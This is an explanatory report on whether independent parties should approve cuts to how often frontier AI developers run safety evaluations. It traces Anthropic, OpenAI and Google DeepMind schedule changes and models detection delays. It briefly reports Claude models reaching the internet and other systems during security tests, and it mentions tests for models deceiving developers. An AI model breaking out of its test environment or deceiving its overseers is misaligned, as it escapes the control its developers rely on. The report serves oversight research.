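# Independent sign-off on reductions in AI safety evaluation frequency

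## Evaluation schedules and what it means to approve a change to them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. For the most part, these companies choose how often to test, and they can usually decide later to test less. Independent sign-off is a rule under which a reduction in testing would take effect only after someone independent of the company had agreed to it.

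### What a safety evaluation tests

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or tends to behave dangerously. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that developers most often test for the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and automate AI research. Tests of behaviour check, for example, whether a model deceives its developers.

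The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, set out the weapons example in a 2024 primer. Ideally, testers would recruit determined people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment and access to the model, and ask them to produce and release a weapon. A control group would try the same without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers run weaker ones. In the expensive versions, volunteers carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty on a harmless substitute. In the cheap versions, the model answers questions about chemistry and biology. A model that cannot answer these questions is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that answers them well may or may not be dangerous.

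A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The same model may do much better with other prompts, further training or access to tools. Testers therefore try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. For instance, they might train a copy of the model not to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI, in a passage that METR quotes, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. The prompts and tools around a model keep improving, which is one reason to test it again even if nobody has retrained it.

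Developers run some evaluations themselves, hire specialist firms to run others, and let some government bodies run their own. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* mentions all three in its report on tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems. The hired firm was Irregular, an Israeli startup, and the government body was Britain's AI Security Institute.

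### Frameworks and schedules

A safety framework is a document describing how a developer will test for and manage severe risks. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Most of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

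A threshold has no effect until somebody tests for it, so most frameworks also contain an evaluation schedule, the rules on when the developer must run its evaluations. METR found such rules in nine of the twelve frameworks. Frameworks began as voluntary documents but are now subject to law in two places. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them decide much of its content.

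The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to describe and justify the points at which they will run lighter evaluations, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

### What makes an evaluation due

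A trigger is an event that makes an evaluation due. The simplest trigger is the passing of time. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, and Microsoft screens the models its framework covers at least every six months.

Other triggers depend on a model's growth, which developers measure in effective compute, or training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer triples its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, required a comprehensive assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one. Anthropic also set a six-month trigger because, according to its explanation quoted by METR, it had no way to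 measure the gains from fine-tuning and better elicitation.

The remaining kind of trigger is a step the developer takes, such as a release. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to AI agents that only its own staff use if those agents substantially extend what AI can do.

Which trigger comes first depends on the pace of development. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes ln 4 / ln *g* years to grow fourfold. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold yearly growth as an illustration. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the rate of progress doubled, the illustrative growth would be 81-fold a year. The fourfold rise would then take under four months, and the compute trigger would come first. Dropping the compute trigger would therefore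 make little difference at the slower pace but a considerable one at the faster pace. The pace does change. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Why a developer might want to test less

A cut is any change that makes evaluations less frequent, narrower or shallower than the current schedule requires. For example, moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests makes evaluations less frequent, dropping cyberattacks from the list of things tested makes them narrower, and replacing a laboratory study with written questions makes them shallower.

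Some of the reasons for cutting evaluation frequency are commercial. Good evaluations take money, skilled staff and time, and an evaluation due before a release delays the income from a finished model.

Other reasons concern the quality of the tests. Careful elicitation is slow, and a short interval can force testers to rush it. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to its framework, gave this reason for lengthening an interval from three months to six in 2024. Also, once every new model passes a question set, the set can no longer show that a model is safe, and running it four times a year adds nothing. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. This difficulty is a reason to change the tests, though it could also be used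 to justify running fewer of them.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security evaluations. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company then suspended outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks, and its own tests briefly, while it built new safeguards. Commercial pressure does not explain this pause, and an approver who treated every reduction as suspect would have misjudged it.

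Any of these reasons may be sound, but the people who offer them also stand to gain. A manager who wants to ship in March and a tester who wants a better test can make the same request. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition as "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company likewise concedes in its framework that safety goals can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. Outsiders cannot easily tell a good reason from a convenient one, because most of what the public knows about these models comes from the developers.

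One argument against requiring independent sign-off is that developers know their own tests better than anyone and sometimes choose the slower course. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. But a company can end a self-imposed delay without outside approval, and it can change its own testing schedule in the same way.

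### Four degrees of power over a change

Suppose a developer's schedule requires biological-weapons tests on its released models every quarter, with the next round due on 1 April. In mid-March its managers decide that twice a year is enough, which would move the next round to 1 July. A second party, meaning anyone other than those managers, could have any of four degrees of power over the change.

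The weakest is notification. The developer writes to the second party that the interval is now six months. The second party can ask why, or object, but nobody has to wait for its reply, and 1 April passes without a test. California's law works in this way for one kind of report. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The default interval is three months, but a developer may set "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. (The clause governs how often the developer reports. It does not govern how often it tests.)

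In a consultation, the managers send the letter before they decide. The second party might answer that the newest model came close to a threshold in the last round and that the April tests should go ahead. The managers have to hear this, but may still reduce the testing. Anthropic has an arrangement of this kind for changes to its framework, which the board approves "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the company's management.

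Under published review, the second party examines the developer's reasons and evidence and publishes an assessment. If it finds the cut unjustified, staff, customers and regulators learn of this, and the managers may back down to avoid embarrassment. This pressure can be considerable, but it may come late. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, its regular public accounts of the dangers its models pose, to comment within 30 days. A reviewer who received the March decision the day it was made and took the full 30 days would publish in mid-April, after the test date.

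A critical review also does not oblige the developer to do anything. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models it looked at were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework ordinarily make the final judgment on whether a Risk Report is adequate.

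Sign-off means that a cut may not take effect without the second party's consent. This makes the second party an approver and the managers' March decision only a request. If the approver refuses, the April tests remain due. The approver could also consent on terms, for instance by allowing half-yearly tests for older models while keeping the newest on the quarterly schedule. If the approver does not respond, the old schedule stays in force until it does, whereas under notification, consultation or published review the cut would go ahead.

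Even sign-off covers only changes to the schedule itself. If a developer keeps its quarterly schedule but fails to test in April, it has broken the schedule without proposing a change to it, so an approver cannot prevent the lapse merely by withholding consent.

### Tied and outside parties

A second party's power is separate from its independence from the developer. A company's board can have full power to refuse a cut in evaluation frequency, but it has a duty to the company and can share the managers' reasons for wanting the cut. A commercial partner also has ties to the developer and may lose money if a launch is delayed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer still to the developer. Its members are leaders within the company, and it makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

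A third party, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, is separate from the company and its investors and partners, and ideally has nothing to gain from an early launch. In practice, the degree of independence varies. A testing firm is a separate company, but the developer may be paying its fees. METR is a separate nonprofit, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's November review. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

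Most of the procedures METR quotes for changing a framework keep the decision inside the company. At Anthropic the board decides, and at G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, a committee of executives does. Magic, a small AI developer, comes closest to involving outsiders. Its board must approve any change to the test score at which full evaluations become due, and takes advice from external experts first, but the board is itself tied to the company. Mathur reported that Amodei has proposed a law under which regulators could block the release or training of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. The law would give an outside body binding power over models, which is different from power over how often a developer tests them.

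## How AI developers have cut their evaluation schedules so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all loosened their rules on when to test their models, and none of them needed an outside body's approval to do so.

Three AI developers' first safety frameworks, published in 2023 and 2024, were fairly specific about when to run evaluations. METR compared them and found that they typically called for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The companies also wrote that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. They have since removed much of the specific timing, and they still decide internally when to evaluate.

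### Anthropic's first schedule

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

The figure of four came from a calculation about safety margins. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, and it aimed for a margin of sixfold growth in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. Suppose a model finishes one round of tests just short of the warning level. By the next round, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to about two-thirds of the dangerous level. The tests now give their warning, and effective compute can still grow by half before the model becomes dangerous,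 so training could continue while the testers worked.

Anthropic expected to test more often as its models improved. It suggested that more capable models might warrant an evaluation after every doubling of effective compute. The company also said that if a model passed a threshold before anyone noticed, it would change its policy to prevent a repeat, for example by evaluating more often.

Anthropic's board had to approve any update to the framework, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company described only one situation that might call for a substantial loosening: an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. It would then consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. The company loosened the framework a year later, but not because of such an emergency.

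### From three months to six

Anthropic published version 2.0 on 15 October 2024 and disclosed the same day that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said that its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation and that the delay had posed minimal risk. The same review found other lapses. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area of risk, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold margin.

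The new version lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month rule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

A three-day delay is weak evidence for adding three months to the interval between evaluations. It shows that testers can use a little more time, which a smaller change could have given them. The old rule seemed to require each round to end within three months of the end of the last one, although nobody could know beforehand how long a round would take. Anthropic could have kept the three-month limit and applied it to the start of each round instead. It did clarify how to count the interval, but it also doubled it to six months. The missing elicitation techniques support the company's case better, because hurried testers are likely to skip them.

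Version 2.0 also changed how an evaluation became due. Anthropic would "routinely" make preliminary assessments to check whether its models had reached the fourfold or the six-month trigger. A comprehensive assessment was due if a model had reached either trigger, or whenever the officer in charge of the framework ordered one. Otherwise the model needed no further testing. Ideally, the company would finish the comprehensive assessment and decide how to respond within about a month of the trigger.

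Anthropic's own estimates of progress suggest that the longer interval would have halved how often it tested. The company estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added another 2.8-fold, for a combined rate of about 11.8-fold. (It estimated a further threefold gain from improvements after the main training run, but the six-month rule covered those.) At 11.8-fold a year, effective compute takes just under seven months to grow fourfold. The time limit would therefore have come first under both sets of rules, though only by a few weeks under the 2024 rules. Anthropic would have tested four times a year under the three-month limit set in 2023 and twice a year under the six-month limit set in 2024.

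Anthropic also dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict one with confidence. Instead, testers would make informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, although the sixfold margin had been its original justification.

Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, it would have to use whatever tests it thought best to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company said this was more practical than having the board approve tests beforehand, because its best tests changed so often. The problem had already come up in the late round, when testers replaced the example tasks in the 2023 framework with others they thought better. Anthropic conceded that one could read the old policy as requiring a formal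 update for this, and such an update would have gone to the board. After October 2024, testers could change their tests without a formal update, so the revision that lengthened the interval also removed a possible internal check on making tests shallower.

Version 2.0 was also stricter in some ways. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that can speed up AI research and promised specialised testing of the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also promised that, about once a year, it would commission an outside review of whether it had followed its procedures.

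The board approved the new version in consultation with the Trust, as the rules required. The most detailed outside response on timing was *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* by Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), who compares AI companies' safety commitments. He considered the new schedule weaker than the original but wrote that six months "seems fine for now". He expected to be less comfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He would then want tests on the final model before release, though he acknowledged that such tests delay releases and give companies a reason to rush.

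Stein-Perlman's main objection was to the word "routinely". If Anthropic checked every two months whether a model was due for a comprehensive assessment, it could check five and a half months after the last one, find that none was due, and not check again until seven and a half months. If the assessment then took a month, the results would arrive after about eight and a half months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already promised an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention, but he wanted the company to write it down. He was right about the text, since a promise to check "routinely" sets no deadline that anyone can hold the company to.

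### Version 3.0

Anthropic revised its framework twice in 2025. According to its change log, those revisions dealt with capability thresholds and security and left the testing schedule unchanged. The company replaced the whole document on 24 February 2026.

Version 3.0 dropped the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that only its own staff use. It describes each model's evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place and the overall risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

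Anthropic has a deadline for publishing Risk Reports but none for running evaluations. If Anthropic evaluates a model in March and publishes a Risk Report in August, the report has to describe the March evaluation, but no rule requires the company to repeat it, even if better elicitation has since made the model more capable. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, so a new model need not get a full analysis of its own. In practice, though, a company would struggle to write a convincing report from old results.

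Anthropic also has two duties between Risk Reports. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. If a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a similar discussion within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses such risks, but it sets no deadline for making that determination. Under the 2023 rules, the model's growth would have triggered a test, possibly before training had finished.

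In its announcement, Anthropic said it had rewritten the framework partly because its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they did not show that it was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards in its old framework.

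The point about biology has some bearing on how often to test. If quick tests are no longer conclusive and slow ones finish too late, a fixed interval between rounds is less useful than it was in 2023. But Anthropic did not make this argument for dropping its triggers. The change log entry describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement, which does not discuss the triggers. When Anthropic changed the interval from three months to six in 2024, it gave the change its own paragraph in the log and a reason, but it did neither when it dropped the triggers.

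Outside critics focused on other changes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. They warned that other companies might use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to see the update more positively, largely because they valued the Risk Reports and thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not honour. Their detailed list of changes does not include the testing triggers.

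The rewrite did narrow the framework's scope. Williams and Freund noticed that it removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had not explained why. Cyberattacks had never had a formal threshold, but the company had promised in 2024 to test for them. The rewrite dropped that promise, though Anthropic continued the testing, as the incidents it disclosed in July 2026 show.

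Williams and Freund also proposed requiring Anthropic's board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. The rule would apply only to releases, so managers would still decide when to run tests.

### Later changes to the reports

Changes to version 3.0 also require the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic made four sets of changes between April and July 2026, two of which affected the timing of its public analyses.

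One change concerned the discussion that Anthropic must publish when it releases a much more capable model. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the new model was compared with those in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it is compared with every model whose relevant risks the company has already analysed in public, including in the documents it publishes alongside new models. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases a much more capable model B and publishes an analysis of it. A month later it releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Model C would need a discussion under version 3.0, because it is much more capable than A, but not under version 3.4, because it is only slightly better than B. The change saves the company from repeating itself, but it also means fewer required analyses when models improve in small steps.

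The other change, in July, allowed Anthropic's Risk Reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A model released during those 30 days may not be covered until the next report, up to six months later. The longest wait for a full report therefore rose from about six months to about seven, although a much more capable model would still need its own analysis on release. Anthropic said it wanted its reports to be more thorough and that last-minute updates made this harder.

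Neither change reduces testing directly, and both are defensible. But they show how a company can alter an evaluation schedule by changing a definition, while leaving the stated figure of three to six months the same.

### Testing that accompanies a release

Anthropic still tests its models when it releases them. With each new model, it publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety evaluations. In an account of how it complies with California's law, Anthropic said it had published these cards for years and noted that the law would make this type of transparency mandatory. Anthropic assumes the same practice in its February 2026 framework, where it contrasts the cards with Risk Reports, which do not appear with every release.

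For a company that releases models often, tying evaluations to releases may well produce more of them than a six-month limit would. Version 3.0 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic now runs fewer tests than it did in 2024. It changed the event that triggers a test. The new trigger is a release, which is a commercial decision that the company times itself. The old trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, didn't depend on any plan to sell the model, so it also covered models in training and models that stayed inside the company.

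Evaluations at release may also be less thorough. Anthropic says it aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards.

The shift also makes lapses harder to find. In 2024 Anthropic could tell that it had finished a round of tests three days late because its rules set a date. An outside reviewer still checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer can check whether a Risk Report came out on time, but not whether a round of tests was late, because tests no longer have a fixed date.

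### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began with a stricter compute trigger than Anthropic's. In the draft of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, it promised to evaluate its models often enough to catch any significant change in their abilities. This included evaluating them before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute had more than doubled or it had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grows 11.8-fold a year, as Anthropic later estimated, it doubles about every three and a half months.

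OpenAI's April 2025 version has no such trigger. Evaluations are now due when the company plans to release a model or, for certain AI agents, to use it internally. OpenAI explained that models could improve without large new training runs, and that it had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent updates, which experts would supplement with slower, deeper tests. By this account, the company was preparing to test more often. It may have done so, but outsiders can't check this against the old trigger because OpenAI removed the only figure that would have let them.

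Under OpenAI's rules, its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly objected that the company had stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes. Tests without fine-tuning are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

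In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These were aims rather than a commitment like Anthropic's, but they were just as specific. The next version (February 2025) replaced both figures with an intention to evaluate the most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might represent an exceptional jump in ability.

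In its announcement, Google DeepMind presented the main changes as stronger security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for applying safeguards, and an approach to the risk that a model might deliberately deceive people. It gave no reason for removing the figures. A third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended some safety reviews to models in large-scale internal use, but did not restore the figures. Like the other companies, Google DeepMind needed no outside consent for the change.

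Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. METR still quoted the quarterly goal in its December 2025 comparison, and it is unclear whether Naver has dropped it since.

### Days where testers once had months

A company can also keep its schedule but give testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the company had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. The sources blamed competition and the pressure to release models quickly.

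OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former staff also criticised OpenAI for testing earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. The company answered that the earlier versions were essentially the same as the final ones.

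Both accounts could be partly true. An automated question set can do in hours what once took weeks, and GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of system when OpenAI began to test it. But automation helps less with open-ended testing, in which a tester finds a dangerous ability by trying things that nobody thought to put in the question set. The tester who needed two months with GPT-4 was describing this kind of work. Similarly, METR reported that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that it expected more elicitation to produce better performance.

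The report relies largely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not publish how long each group had. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for an evaluation, so even if every detail is correct, the company did not change its written schedule, and an approver with power only over that schedule would have had nothing to approve.

### Who approved each change

The table sets out the changes to written rules, followed by the shorter testing times at OpenAI.

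| Case | Before | After | Reason the company gave | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise or six months of improvements | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough testing | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fourfold and six-month triggers | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | General reasons for the rewrite; none specific to the triggers | Board, in consultation with the Trust |
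| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Extra analyses measured against the latest Risk Report; reports current at publication | Extra analyses measured against any model already analysed; reports up to 30 days behind | For the 30 days, more thorough reports | Board, in consultation with the Trust |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Aim of testing at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regular" tests of the most powerful models | None in the announcement | The company itself |
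| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests at every doubling of effective compute, among other times | Tests tied mainly to planned releases and some internal uses | Automated tests can keep up with frequent updates | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, testing time reported in April 2025 | Six months for GPT-4 | Days for some testers of newer models | More efficient, automated evaluations | No approval needed, as no written rule changed |

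## What testing less often costs

With a longer interval between safety evaluations, a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for longer. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining tests get better and how fast models improve between tests.

### The average delay

The detection delay is the time between a model crossing a capability threshold and a test showing that it has. To calculate the average delay, suppose a developer tests every *T* months, and each test has a probability *p* of catching a dangerous ability that the model already has. Suppose also that the model crosses the threshold at a random moment between two tests.

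The next test then comes after *T*/2 months on average. If it misses the ability, the developer has to wait another *T* months for the next chance. On average it takes 1/*p* tests to catch the ability, so the average number of misses is 1/*p* − 1, and each miss adds *T* months. The mean delay is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If a developer tests every three months but rushes, so that each round catches a dangerous ability only half the time, its mean delay in detecting it is 3 × (2 − 0.5), or 4.5 months. If the developer moves to half-yearly tests and the extra time raises the chance of detection to 0.9, the mean delay falls to 6 × (1.11 − 0.5), or about 3.7 months. Testing less often can therefore make detection faster, so Anthropic's stated reason for moving to six months in 2024, that short intervals led to rushed elicitation, can be sound in principle.

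The improvement has to be large, though. If the half-yearly tests caught the ability 70% of the time, the mean delay would still rise to about 5.6 months. They match the old schedule only when they catch it 80% of the time. In general, if quarterly tests catch a share *p*, half-yearly tests must catch 4*p*/(2 + *p*) to give the same mean delay.

| Chance that a quarterly test catches the ability | Mean delay with quarterly tests | Chance a half-yearly test needs to match it |
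|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 months | 52% |
| 40% | 6 months | 67% |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 80% |
| 60% | 3.5 months | 92% |
| 67% | 3 months | 100% |
| 80% | 2.25 months | None is high enough |

Even a perfect test run every six months detects a new ability three months late on average, and quarterly tests that catch two thirds of abilities already do as well. If they catch more than two thirds, no improvement in quality can make up for doubling the interval. So a developer that wants to test half as often to improve quality has to argue that its present tests miss more than a third of abilities. Anthropic did not quite argue this in 2024. It wrote that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but it also believed that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. If its quarterly tests were that reliable, doubling the interval probably lengthened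 the average delay. The company may have been thinking of later rounds, which would be harder to do well in three months.

Schedules with the same average delay in detecting dangerous abilities can still carry different risks. Quarterly tests that each catch half of the abilities present and half-yearly tests that each catch 80% both have a mean delay of 4.5 months. The quarterly tests find 50% of dangerous abilities within three months, compared with 40% for the half-yearly tests, but they leave more undiscovered after a year, about 6% compared with 4%.

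A developer can also alternate the two, running the quick test one quarter and the thorough test the next. With the same chances of 0.5 and 0.9, the mean delay would be about 2.6 months, shorter than under either schedule alone.

Running a test also adds to the delay. METR, for example, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, using about 1,000 runs per model. These runs should take about a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that equipment failures and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Laboratory studies take much longer, which limits how often a developer can run its best tests.

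### How far models move between tests

The same delay between tests is more dangerous when models improve faster. If ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) between tests *T* months apart. Doubling the interval squares this factor.

METR's measurements give one estimate of *D*. METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days among models released since 2023. Its older set of tasks had given 165 days for the same period. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so the exact figure may have changed slightly.

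If task length doubles every 131 days, it grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. The pace may since have risen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic has an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate used a broad index of abilities, but the last row of the table assumes that task length sped up equally.

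| Doubling time of task length | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days (METR's estimate for all models) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 131 days (METR's estimate for models since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 65 days (twice as fast) | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |

At the doubled pace, a developer that tests every three months sees as much progress between tests as it would previously have seen in six months.

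This growth matters because developers rely on warning signs, meaning weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify* that this approach needs a large enough gap between the warning and the danger, and frequent enough tests to catch the warning in time. They argue that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap or be sure that one exists.

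Suppose the gap is a fourfold rise in task length. At METR's rate, a model would take about 8.6 months to cross it. Half-yearly tests that catch 90% of warning signs would fail to give a warning in time in about 6% of cases. At twice that rate, the gap would last only 4.3 months and the tests would fail in about 36% of cases, mostly because no test would take place during the gap. Quarterly tests of the same quality would reduce the failure rate to about 6%.

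All of this depends on a measure that is becoming less reliable. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the uncertainty is large even below that level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The tasks are also mostly software work, and biology may follow a different trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that the tasks are far tidier than real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests. If he is right, the growth figures in the table are too high for everyday work. They may be more accurate for cyberattacks, because some cyberattack tasks,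 like METR's, have a clear goal and an obvious sign of success.

### Faster falls in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, another measure of progress, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

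Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it used to in three and a half years.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links some levels of loss to particular advances, though a fall in loss does not translate neatly into new abilities. The company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. It expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At the recent rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months, so one that tested every six months could pass both levels between tests.

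The recent rate may not last. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the work. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. If gw is right, the loss may soon fall more slowly again. But a fixed interval between evaluations would still have been a poor fit for 2026, because it allows the same number of months whether progress is fast or slow.

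### Calendar and compute triggers

A calendar trigger is easy to check, since anyone can see whether six months have passed, but only a compute trigger brings tests forward when development speeds up.

Effective compute is harder to measure than time, because someone has to estimate how much more efficient training methods have become. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If the compute used for training also grows 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, effective compute takes between 5.9 and 6.7 months to grow fourfold, so the choice of estimate moves a test by less than a month. A sudden gain in efficiency would be harder to handle, especially because the developer makes the estimate and may have a launch planned.

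Leaving efficiency out would be worse, because a company can evidently produce much stronger models without ever-larger training runs, and a trigger based on raw compute might then never require a test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

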